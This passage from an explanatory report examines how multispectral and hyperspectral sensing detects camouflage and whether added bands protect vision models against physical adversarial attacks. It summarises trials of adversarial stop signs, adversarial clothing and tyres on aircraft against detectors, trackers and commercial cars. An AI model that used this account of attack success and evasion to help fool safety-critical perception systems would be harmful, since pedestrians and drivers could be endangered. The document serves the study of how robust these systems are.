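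Mixed pixels cause a similar error. If the original paint covers a fifth of a pixel and leaves cover the rest, the near-infrared reading is 0.384, and the angle to a pure leaf falls from 30° to about 2.5°. The matched filter gives this pixel a score of 0.2, exactly the share that the paint covers. But if the variation followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation of 0.05, about 9% of ordinary vegetation pixels would also score 0.2 or more in the near-infrared band. More bands reduce these false alarms if the paint also differs from leaves in those bands.

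The matched filter also depends on knowing the target's spectrum. Manolakis, Lockwood and colleagues point out in *Robust Matched Filters for Target Detection in Hyperspectral Imaging Data* that this spectrum may be measured inaccurately, or the material may vary. For unfamiliar camouflage there may be no measured spectrum, leaving only the anomaly score.

More bands make the background harder to estimate. The covariance matrix contains 10 distinct numbers for four bands and 20,100 for 200, and the detector has to estimate all of them from the pixels of the scene. *Automatic Target Detection for Sparse Hyperspectral Images* warns of large errors when there are many bands relative to the available samples, unless the software simplifies the estimate.

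### Why leaves are hard to imitate

A leaf's spectrum has several features with different causes, so a paint or fabric that reproduces one may not reproduce the others. The table follows *Design and Application of Bionic Camouflage Materials Simulating Spectral Reflection Characteristics* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a review of materials that imitate plants.

| Feature | Wavelengths (nm) | Cause in the leaf | Problem for imitations |
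|---|---|---|---|
| Small green peak | About 550 | Chlorophyll absorbs less green than blue or red | Few, since matching the colour is enough |
| Steep rise, called the red edge | 680–750 | Chlorophyll stops absorbing and the cells scatter more light | The rise is too gentle or in the wrong place |
| High plateau | 800–1,300 | Light scatters where air meets cell walls | Some pigments absorb light here |
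| Deep dips | Near 1,450 and 1,940 | Water absorbs the light | Most materials contain little or no water |

Healthy leaves reflect less than 15% of visible light but 40% to 60% of light on the near-infrared plateau. A material that imitates them therefore has to change from dark to bright within a few dozen nanometres of wavelength, then become dark again where water absorbs. Some researchers have used chlorophyll itself, but outside the leaf it breaks down within a day in light. Leaves also change colour with the seasons, while most imitations have one fixed spectrum.

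The review concludes that existing green camouflage can generally match vegetation in a few broad bands but not in hundreds of narrow ones, and that hyperspectral sensors could in theory identify all artificial camouflage. That theory leaves out natural variation. Leaves differ from one another, and pixels that contain leaves, twigs and soil vary even more. A detector has to tolerate these differences, so a material does not have to match any one leaf exactly.

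Camouflage materials are also improving. Lin, Ren and colleagues describe one material that closely resembles both green and yellow leaves from ultraviolet to thermal infrared. The trade magazine Spectroscopy reports on a laboratory camouflage that covers more than 80% of the atmospheric windows, the wavelength ranges that air lets through. Neither result shows how well a large object would stay hidden outdoors after months of use.

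### Camouflage clothing on grass

Measurements of camouflage clothing support the expectation that imitations get worse at longer wavelengths. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Camouflage Characteristics and Recognition Ability of Targets*, laid four types of camouflage clothing on grass and recorded them in 89 bands from 449 to 801 nanometres and 238 bands from 850 to 1,798 nanometres. They left out wavelengths where the atmosphere made the readings too noisy. The table shows the lowest and highest values among the four suits, with angles converted to degrees.

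| Wavelengths (nm) | Spectral angle to grass | Typical difference in reflectance |
|---|---|---|
| 449–681 | 3.2–5.8° | 0.02–0.05 |
| 681–801 | 4.4–13.9° | 0.12–0.23 |
| 950–1,350 | 3.6–12.8° | 0.10–0.28 |
| 1,450–1,698 | 9.0–14.2° | 0.13–0.35 |

Up to 681 nanometres, the suits' spectra were close to that of grass in both shape and brightness. Beyond that, their brightness differed much more, but three of the four still had nearly the same spectral shape as grass between 950 and 1,350 nanometres, with spectral angles of 3.6° to 4.5°. All four had a clearly different shape only beyond 1,450 nanometres. Zhao and colleagues conclude that near infrared reveals camouflage clothing, but their near-infrared range extends well into short-wave infrared, where the difference in shape was most consistent.

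The position of the bands matters as well as their number. One suit was 3.5° from grass below 681 nanometres and 4.5° above it, but 10.3° over the whole range from 449 to 801. Two other suits showed the same effect. The curves for the suits and grass had similar shapes within each part of the range, and differed mostly in the size of the step between the two parts. Two bands, one on each side of the red edge, could record that step.

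The researchers compared one uniform patch of each suit with one patch of grass. They do not report how much two patches of grass differ, so it is unclear whether an angle of 4° exceeds natural variation.

#### The same paint on wood and steel

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues sprayed the same camouflage paints on wooden and steel plates to test whether a sensor could tell the materials apart. It could not do so with dark green paint, because the angles between painted wood and painted steel were only 2.1° to 4.3° in every range. A light military green looked the same on both materials in visible light but produced an angle of 13.1° between 950 and 1,350 nanometres.

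A camera that records reflected light measures only an object's surface, however many bands it has, so a wooden decoy in the right paint can closely resemble a steel vehicle. Radar might distinguish the two more easily, because metal reflects radio waves strongly.

#### Comparing fabrics with satellite images

Field trials are expensive, especially in remote places. Dethye and Vandewal (2025), in *Evaluation of military camouflage using hyperspectral satellite data*, propose a quick first assessment instead. They measure the spectra of fabrics in a laboratory from 380 to 2,500 nanometres and compare them with every pixel of a hyperspectral satellite image, using the spectral angle and one other measure of similarity. The resulting map shows where each fabric would blend in best. Their test image contained woodland, urban areas and the transition between them.

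The method ranks fabrics and places but does not measure detection, because the fabrics are not in the image. Each satellite pixel also averages a large area of ground, so a fabric that matches this average may still differ from each tree or bare patch next to it when a drone records the scene from 50 metres.

### Camouflaged objects under a drone

In *Adopting Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection for Near Real-Time Camouflage Detection in Multispectral Imagery* (Hupel and Stütz, 2022), researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich tested how well anomaly detectors could find real objects placed in the field. They flew a drone at 50 metres with cameras that recorded an ordinary colour image and six separate bands: blue, green, red, red edge, near infrared and thermal infrared. The objects included military nets, tarpaulins, artificial grass, an artificial hedge and people in uniform lying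 in the shade of a tree. Two grey cars also served as targets because they were nearly the same colour as the road.

The table gives each anomaly detector's area under the curve introduced earlier, where 1 is perfect. The global detector compares each pixel with the whole image, and the local one compares it with its neighbourhood. The last column gives the results with three vegetation indices added, which are ratios calculated from the existing bands.

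| Target | Global detector | Local detector | Local detector with indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey tarpaulin | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Green tarpaulin | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Artificial grass | 0.968 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Flat camouflage net | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Grey cars | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.975 |
| Three-dimensional net | Below 0.9 | 0.960 | 0.972 |
| People in uniform | Below 0.9 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
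| Artificial hedge | Below 0.9 | 0.906 | 0.989 |

The hedge lay in shadow, where every band except thermal recorded little light, and the people covered few pixels. The indices helped most with the hedge. They added no new measurements, but they combined the recorded bands in a way that helped the detector make better use of them. One index is (near infrared − blue) ÷ (near infrared + blue). It is 0.80 for the leaf and 0.41 for the paint in the earlier example, and it stays the same if shade dims both bands equally.

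These scores are probably optimistic. The 23 scenes were overlapping or adjacent sections of a few large images from the end of May 2021, so the same objects appear in several scenes. Hupel and Stütz also tried several settings for each target and reported the best, but someone searching for an unknown object could not choose the neighbourhood size to suit it.

#### High scores and many false alarms

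*Sensor Performance Modelling for Camouflage Detection in Airborne Multispectral Imagery* (Hupel, 2025) summarises this study and three later ones. The later studies used 853 scenes from spring, summer and autumn, and their results cover 11 kinds of target. Averaged over these targets, the local detector's area under the curve was 0.98, but the overlap between the region it flagged and the true target was only 0.25.

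Both figures can be true because targets fill so little of the image. In an image of 512 by 512 pixels, a target of 2,500 pixels would cover about 1%. A detector that flags 90% of the target and only 3% of the background would flag 2,250 target pixels and almost 7,800 background pixels. The overlap would be about 0.22, and more than three quarters of the flagged pixels would be wrong. A human analyst could work with such a map, but it would be too unreliable for a vehicle that braked for every flagged patch.

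#### Which bands made the targets visible

The second study scored how clearly each target stood out in each band. The score is the squared difference in brightness between target and background, multiplied by factors that fall when either is uneven. The average over all targets was 0.010 to 0.012 in the three colour bands, 0.017 in thermal and 0.023 in both red edge and near infrared.

In *Measuring and Predicting Sensor Performance for Camouflage Detection in Multispectral Imagery*, the best band depended on the target. Near infrared ranked first for green and grey targets but last for yellow ones, for which red was best. The researchers trained models to predict the best band from the texture of the colour image. The most accurate model was right in 56% of the test scenes, compared with 47% for a fixed ranking that ignored the scene.

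In the third study, the detectors received the colour image and only the three separate bands that the model had ranked highest, instead of all six. Leaving out the other three had almost no effect on the local detector, whose average area under the curve fell from 0.982 to 0.979 while its overlap rose from 0.25 to 0.26.

The fourth study searched for the most useful ratio of bands. The table gives averages over all targets and four detectors.

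| Input | Area under the curve | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded bands only | 0.959 | 0.20 |
| With the best two-band index | 0.970 | 0.24 |
| With the best six-band index | 0.970 | 0.27 |

The two-band index did as well as the six-band index on the first measure and slightly worse on the second. But with each index, the detectors also received all the recorded bands, so the result does not show that two bands are enough. The search also favoured the most common kind of target. Yellow nets were much less visible in either index than in the plain red band.

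Hupel does not report running the detectors on the colour image alone. The studies therefore show that these bands can reveal camouflage, but not how many more objects the detectors found because of the infrared bands. He also cautions that the small number of target types makes it hard to predict how well the methods would detect other types.

### Four bands out of 25

*Camouflaged Target Detection Based on Snapshot Multispectral Imaging* (2021), a study from Fuzhou University in China, reports accuracy above 99% and a false alarm rate below 0.2% with only four bands. The camera recorded 25 bands between about 660 and 975 nanometres in a single exposure. The targets were two camouflage nets. One was designed to resist spectral reconnaissance, and its spectrum was close to that of vegetation throughout the camera's range.

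The detector is a relative of the matched filter. It gives each pixel the score

y = dᵀR⁻¹x / dᵀR⁻¹d

where d is the known spectrum of the net and R records how the bands vary together across the image. A pixel with exactly the net's spectrum scores 1, and the filter keeps the average score of everything else as low as possible. The software then sets a threshold and keeps only the largest connected area.

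The 99% is the share of pixels labeled correctly. If a net fills 1% of the image, a program that found nothing would also label 99% of the pixels correctly. The F1 score is more useful because it combines the share of flagged pixels that belong to the net with the share of the net that the detector found. With four bands on a sunlit lawn, the F1 score was about 0.91 for the net designed against infrared sensors. For the other net, it was above 0.9 with more than five bands.

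Several choices made the task easier. The researchers measured the nets' spectra with the same camera, which gave the detector exact spectra to match. Keeping only the largest area removes most false alarms but would also remove a second net. They chose the four bands using data from the same three ground-level scenes they then tested them on. When they moved the camera to a drone at 50 metres, detection with four bands became much worse, and they suspect that other bands would have suited that scene better. Performance also fell sharply below 800 lux, roughly the light of a very dull day.

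Most of the other methods in the comparison became less accurate as bands were removed, but one improved considerably when the number fell from 25 to 12. The researchers suggest that redundant bands can do more harm than good.

### Learned models that look for camouflage

Neural networks can combine spectra with shape, and they also benefit from infrared bands. *MCOD* (2025) introduced the first large set of multispectral images for detecting camouflage. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained a network on 1,027 of these images and tested it on 500, first with three colour bands and then with all eight. They report the F-measure, which, like the F1 score, combines how correct and how complete the detections are.

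| Network | Colour | Eight bands |
|---|---|---|
| SINet | 0.335 | 0.369 |
| CODCEF | 0.359 | 0.444 |
| C2FNet-V2 | 0.553 | 0.654 |
| PCNet | 0.149 | 0.386 |
| Gupta and Gupta's network | 0.707 | 0.805 |

Every network improved with more bands. Each ran on the same images with and without the added bands, a matched comparison that the drone studies lack. But network design mattered even more. Gupta and Gupta's network scored higher with colour alone than any of the 11 earlier networks did with eight bands.

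The gain probably came mainly from near infrared. Objects had about twice as much contrast with their background in the two near-infrared bands as in the colour bands. Four of the visible bands were so strongly correlated (above 0.82) that they carried largely the same information. In one image, an insect's average reflectance was nearly the same as that of its surroundings in all six visible bands but very different in near infrared.

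Similar tests can now use more bands. *HyperCOD* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides 350 hyperspectral images of camouflaged objects, each with 200 bands according to Gupta and Gupta. A useful experiment would train one network on three, eight and 200 bands from the same scenes.

### A few well-chosen bands or many

A few bands in separate parts of the spectrum seem to provide most of the benefit for finding known types of camouflage in vegetation. The step in reflectance at the red edge separated clothing from grass, two bands separated a vehicle from trees, and three of six bands were enough for the drone detectors. This fits the finding that neighbouring channels carry mostly the same information.

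Extra bands add redundant data and make the estimate of the background less reliable. Hyperspectral sensors also provide less spatial detail in exchange for more spectral detail, as Manolakis, Marden and Shaw note. Larger pixels more often mix materials, and mixing can reduce a spectral difference of 30° to 2.5°. A camera with 200 bands can therefore miss a small object that a four-band camera with smaller pixels would detect.

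The best choice of bands depends on the target, the background and the light. Near infrared was the best band for green objects and the worst for yellow ones. The Fuzhou study cites earlier experiments in which the most useful wavelengths were 680 to 720 nanometres for jungle camouflage and 330 to 380 nanometres for snow camouflage. A system with four fixed bands may therefore work well in one season and poorly in the next.

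Using many bands may help more against an opponent who knows the bands and adapts than it did in these trials. The researchers selected bands by testing which ones revealed a fixed collection of objects. If a system used the same few bands for years, camouflage makers would have to match vegetation only in those. With many bands, they would have to match it at the red edge, on the plateau and in the water dips all at once, which existing materials do poorly. However, no trial let camouflage makers respond to the detector's choice of bands.

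### From hiding in vegetation to fooling a model

The differences between materials do not depend on the detector, so they also matter for attacks on learned models. It is hard to make an object that looks like leaves in visible, near-infrared and short-wave infrared light. This difficulty supports the earlier explanation of why painted patterns failed against the 13-band cloud detector.

The detection rates carry over much less well. Camouflage has to resemble its surroundings, while adversarial clothing only has to make a model produce the wrong output and may look nothing like its surroundings. Against a forest, an anomaly detector might flag a wearer whom a pedestrian detector missed. On a street, it would also flag cars, signs and other people's coats. A matched filter would not solve this, because pedestrians wear many different materials and have no common spectrum to search for.

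Correcting for lighting is also harder on a vehicle. Zhao's team and the Fuzhou team both used white reference surfaces to do this. A moving car passes between sun and shade without such a reference in view, and an error in the correction can look like a difference in material.

The net designed against spectral reconnaissance was the closest these trials came to an adaptive opponent, but its makers had not designed it against this detector, which also had the net's own spectrum to search for. The learned models were not tested against an adaptive opponent either, and digital attacks on other hyperspectral networks have shown how much small computed changes can reduce accuracy.

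A difference between materials protects a system only if its software uses it. The shaded hedge was already distinguishable in the recorded bands, but the detector found it reliably only after the researchers added the right ratios. Likewise, a pedestrian detector with a near-infrared band may record a 30° difference between a painted board and a bush but fail to use it, because ordinary training does not require it to check whether something that looks like a bush also reflects light like one.

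## What systems in use can and cannot show

Waymo and Zoox, two US robotaxi companies, combine colour cameras with LiDAR and radar, and both have reported using thermal cameras. Hyperspectral cameras have been used on cars only for research. The largest test of physical attacks on commercial cars covers sign recognition, which uses a single camera. It suggests an attack that fools a detector in most frames can still fail against a complete system, but it cannot show how much an added band contributes to protection.

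### What cars, drones and satellites carry

Waymo (2026) lists 17-megapixel cameras, LiDAR, radar and microphones in its sixth-generation driving system. An earlier announcement, Waymo (2024), gives the numbers as 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars. In *Designed to deliver* (2021), Waymo wrote that it had included thermal cameras to help detect people at night and in bad weather. The 2026 description does not mention thermal cameras, so it is unclear whether the current cars have any.

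The evidence on Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is also mixed. In *FLIR to Provide Thermal Imaging Cameras for Zoox Robotaxi*, Clayton, a general manager at the manufacturer FLIR, confirmed that Zoox's vehicle carried FLIR thermal cameras when it was unveiled. A Zoox director told Wessling (2023), in *Inside Zoox's upgraded robotaxi test fleet*, that the pods at the vehicle's four corners held LiDAR, cameras and long-wave infrared (thermal) sensors. But a Zoox brochure (2025) and Driving Vision News' *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026) list only cameras, radars and LiDAR. Zoox might have counted thermal cameras as cameras in the brochure.

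At least two sensor pods cover each area around a Zoox vehicle. This overlap protects against a broken or dirty sensor, but much less against a pattern that fools a particular kind of sensor, because the second pod has the same kinds of sensors and views the object from only a slightly different angle.

Tesla removed radar and ultrasonic sensors to rely on cameras alone. According to the blog post *Zoox gets more different with thermal cameras*, Tesla considers the complexity of sensor fusion a drawback, while Zoox believes that extra information is always valuable if the fusion is done right. The post also notes that a thermal camera may not see people well when the air is about 37 °C.

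| System | Status in 2026 | Bands and sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, sixth generation | Driverless operation | Colour cameras, LiDAR, radar |
| Zoox robotaxi | Driverless service | Colour cameras, LiDAR, radar; also thermal, according to statements up to 2023 |
| Tesla cars | On sale | Cameras |
| Sentinel-2 satellites | Routine operation | 13 bands, visible to short-wave infrared |
| WorldView-3 satellite | Commercial operation | 16 bands, visible to short-wave infrared |
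| HSI-Drive test car | Research | 25 bands, red and near infrared |

Zoox's vehicle is past the prototype stage. In the summer of 2026, US regulators cleared the company to charge for rides, and Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) reported that the paid service would begin in August.

Satellites have carried more bands than cars for years, but a model need not use them all. The cloud detector described earlier used only three. The drone manufacturer DJI sells a farm-survey drone with a colour camera and four separate bands, and another drone with colour and thermal cameras. Both mainly produce maps and pictures for people, so the extra bands may not feed a detector that steers the drone.

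Waymo and Zoox do not explain in these documents how their software combines data from the sensors or how much it relies on each one, so their sensor lists don't show how many sensors an attacker would have to fool.

### What more bands cost the defender

HSI-Drive, a project at the University of the Basque Country, illustrates the trade-off between the number of bands and spatial resolution. Basterretxea, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and Echanobe (2026), in *Challenges in Hyperspectral Imaging for Autonomous Driving*, describe recording road scenes with a 25-band camera on a car. They chose the camera because it was fast and relatively inexpensive and had acceptable resolution. Tiny filters cover its sensor in repeating five-by-five blocks, and each filter passes one band to one pixel, so each band is recorded at only one pixel in 25.

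Narrow bands collect little light. The 25-band camera covers 600 to 975 nanometres, so each band is about 15 nanometres wide if the bands divide the range evenly. A filter in a colour camera passes roughly 100 nanometres. If the light is equally intense across wavelengths, the 25-band camera would need an exposure nearly seven times as long to collect the same light per pixel. If a colour camera needs 5 milliseconds, the 25-band camera would need about 33 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost half a metre. A shorter exposure would make the image noisier.

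The filters also reduce resolution, because 25 pixels on the sensor become one pixel with 25 values. A pedestrian 100 pixels tall on the sensor is 20 pixels tall in the finished image. HSI-Drive's images have about 87,000 pixels, while one of Waymo's cameras has almost 200 times as many.

#### More pixels or more bands

In *HSI-Road Relabeled*, Shah, Mehmood and colleagues (2026) compared these losses with the benefit of extra bands. They trained six segmentation models to distinguish asphalt, concrete, dirt, water and grass, using 3,799 pairs of colour and 25-band near-infrared images. The table gives the results for the model that did best on full-resolution colour.

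| Input | Pixels per image | Average overlap with the true areas |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, full resolution | 901,000 | 82.7% |
| Colour, reduced resolution | 74,000 | 77.0% |
| Near infrared | 74,000 | 73.4% |
| Reduced colour and near infrared | 74,000 | 79.7% |

Across the six models, reducing the resolution of the colour images lowered accuracy by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Adding the 25 near-infrared bands recovered about two of those points, with the most consistent gains for water. Trading resolution for bands therefore reduced accuracy overall in this test. However, the researchers drew the true areas on the full-resolution colour images, which may have favoured those images, and they did not try adding near infrared to full-resolution colour. They also did not attack any of the models, so the results measure the trade's effect on accuracy but not any protection the extra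 bands might provide.

Part of the loss came from imperfect alignment of the two cameras. After correction, matched points were still 1.2 near-infrared pixels apart on average, or about four pixels in the original colour image. A single camera with a filter mosaic has a smaller version of this problem, because neighbouring filters sample slightly different points. HSI-Drive's software corrects for this by interpolation.

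#### Changing light

A camera on a moving car has no white reference surface in view to correct for changes in light. Basterretxea and colleagues therefore wrote software that searches each frame for the most reflective surface, usually a road marking or a white vehicle, and uses it to estimate the scene's brightness. The software has to exclude headlights and traffic lights, and it sometimes selects the sky.

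Basterretxea and colleagues' earlier method scaled every pixel to the same overall brightness. Like the spectral angle, this reduced the effect of shadows but discarded real differences in brightness between materials. In a test with five classes, their new correction raised the overlap score, weighted to give rare classes more influence, from 87.8% to 90.0%. They acknowledge that accurate correction is impossible in changing outdoor light. A detector on a car would therefore have to tolerate larger differences in spectrum than one in a laboratory, which would also let less exact imitations pass.

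#### Computation and training data

Adding spectral bands requires either more computing power or lower resolution. At equal resolution, a 25-band image contains about eight times as much data as a colour image. A single 128-band image in Hyperspectral City has 344 million values, so at 20 images per second a car's computer would have to process almost seven billion values each second. Images in HSI-Drive have only 2.2 million values each, fewer than a one-megapixel colour photograph, because their resolution is reduced to make room for the extra bands.

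Labelled images are also scarce. Hyperspectral City has 1,330, and HSI-Drive has 752. In the latest version of HSI-Drive, pedestrians make up 0.51% of the labelled pixels and water 0.02%. Shah, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Scale Spectral Attention Module-based Hyperspectral Segmentation in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* that water appears in only two images of the previous version.

The best HSI-Drive model reached an overlap score of 97.6% for road but only 67.0% for pedestrians. Both figures may be too high because the annotators left edges and unclear areas unlabelled. A model that is weak at recognising ordinary pedestrians is a poor basis for detecting people who are trying to hide.

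#### Cameras that a car could use

Shah and colleagues reviewed 216 commercial multispectral and hyperspectral cameras for use in cars. Only four offered at least 20 images per second, one megapixel and 30 bands. None of the 216 met the lowest automotive temperature standard, which requires operation from −40 to +85 °C. The hyperspectral cameras used 18.6 watts on average, about twice as much as the multispectral ones.

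All four cameras work between 380 and 980 nanometres, so they would not measure heat. The 30-band condition also excludes cameras with a few well-chosen bands, which provided most of the benefit in the camouflage trials.

Price is harder to judge, because Shah and colleagues describe the cost as high but give no unit prices, while Basterretxea and colleagues expect that mass production could bring the cost of filter-covered chips close to that of ordinary ones. For now, a thermal camera is the more practical addition, since the usual type is light and uses little power.

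### From missed frames to a missed stop sign

A car's tracker links detections over time, so the car does not act on each frame separately. The tracker typically starts following an object after several consecutive detections and drops it only after a run of misses. Suppose it drops an object after five consecutive misses, and an attack hides the object in 60% of frames, with each frame independent of the others. The chance that a given five consecutive frames are all misses is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the attack hides the object in 90% of frames, the chance is about 59%.

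Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks on stop signs survive this process. They printed signs with attack patterns from earlier research, placed them beside a real road and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They then entered the detection rate at each distance into a driving simulator that included a tracker, route planning and brakes. The simulated car approached at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each speed.

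The most effective attack hid the sign from the detector 71.2% of the time, averaged over distance, but none of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run a stop sign. The attacks worked mainly at long range, where some detectors missed even ordinary signs. One detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before the car had to brake, so the tracker picked up the sign in time.

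This result does not show that tracking makes a car safe. When the researchers redesigned the attacks to account for the whole system, the share of runs in which the car passed the stop line rose by about 70 percentage points on average. One of the original attacks also caused violations in up to 50% of runs when they changed the tracker and brake settings.

Pedestrians were also less well protected than stop signs. An adversarial T-shirt from earlier research led to simulated collisions in 47% of runs on average without redesign, and in 82% after it was redesigned. Testing only stop signs would have made the protection look much stronger.

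The simulation may also underestimate the danger because it removed detections at random. On a real road, consecutive frames look alike, so a detector that misses an object in one frame is likely to miss it in the next. This makes long runs of misses more common, and long runs cause a tracker to drop an object.

Tracking can also fail without an attacker. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a stopped Zoox vehicle could in rare cases lose track of a person lying beside it and start moving again.

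### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, using altered signs that consistently fooled a car under real driving conditions. One success does not show how common the weakness is, so Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They reproduced three published attacks designed to stop systems from detecting signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they generated each attack using two public detectors. Some cars recognised only stop signs or only speed limit signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign and attack.

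The attacks failed in all three runs in 28 of the 30 cases and succeeded in all three in the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the same attacks succeeded 51.6% of the time on average when transferred to other models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. The attack with the highest success rate in the original papers, 89.8%, failed against every car.

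Three runs provide little evidence about any one combination. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three runs 6% of the time. For safety, the cars drove at only 5 miles per hour, so the 50-metre approach took about 22 seconds, compared with about three at 35 miles per hour. This gave the cars much more time to recognise a sign, so the attacks might work better at normal speeds.

#### Cars that remember a sign

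Wang, Xie and colleagues found that some of the cars keep signs in memory for much longer than a typical tracker, which drops an object within about three seconds. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still reacted to the sign after 60 seconds in every attempt.

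To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might recognise it. Let p be the chance that it succeeds at one such moment, and suppose that there are n independent moments. The chances of hiding a real sign and of creating a false one are then

hiding: pⁿ

creation: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall in 35% of cases, while a creation attack that works 10% of the time at each succeeds in 65%. Memory therefore makes real objects harder to hide and false ones easier to plant, as the either-detector rule does across sensors. When the team recalculated earlier results to include memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from 50–90% to at most 6.6%, even for attackers with full knowledge of the detector.

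However, sign memory cannot explain all the attacks' failures on the road. Every attack failed on the car that did not retain signs, and the only car fooled was one that did. The attacks' poor transfer from the public detectors to the cars' own software probably also contributed.

A remembered position is also less useful for a pedestrian than for a sign, because the pedestrian moves. In the visible-thermal clothing trial, detectors missed people in 71% of cases on average. At 20 frames per second, such a detector would still find the person in about six frames each second. If those frames were spread evenly, many trackers could probably follow the person. If the detections came only when the wearer faced a particular direction, the tracker might lose the person for long enough to matter. The trial did not include a tracker or a braking system, and neither study of stop signs included a second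 sensor, so the effect of two-band clothing on a complete vehicle is unknown.

### Deception outside research

The best-known case comes from the war in Ukraine. In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many machine vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. She gave this as an example of how simple objects can confuse such models.

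Moore's remark supports the idea that the tyres can affect some models, which makes their stated purpose plausible, but an American official cannot establish what Russia intended. Moore gave no error rates and did not identify a weapon that had missed its target because of the tyres, so their effect in combat is unproven.

Tyres also differ from the computed patterns in most of the research. Placed on an aircraft, tyres change its outline and texture so that it no longer resembles the pictures in a model's training data. A defender could probably reduce the problem by adding pictures of tyre-covered aircraft to that data. Rubber and painted metal warm and cool at different rates, so the tyres might also disturb a thermal image without being designed to.

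### Why few reported attacks prove little

Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026. If nobody had attacked them in that distance, and any attack would have come to light, the true rate would probably be below three attacks per 200 million miles, or one per 67 million. That would put an upper bound on how often people attack the cars, but it would not show how often attacks succeed, because estimating that requires the number of attempts, including failed ones.

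A successful hiding attack may also look like an ordinary error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 Zoox robotaxis whose software might not detect heavy smoke, despite their many sensors, and this fault did not involve an attack. If a car missed a pedestrian in adversarial clothing, investigators would need the sensor recordings, and probably the clothing itself, to tell the attack from such a fault.

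Researchers do not always publish every detail of a weakness they find. Wang, Xie and colleagues told the manufacturer about the car they had fooled, but their agreement with the companies kept them from naming the model. Car owners therefore cannot tell from the paper whether their own car is affected.

Attackers have also had little reason to develop some of these methods. Clothing that fools both colour and thermal cameras offers no advantage against a car that has only colour cameras, and few cars on the road are known to use thermal cameras for automated driving. Cross-band attacks would therefore be rare now even if they worked well, but could become more common as thermal cameras spread.
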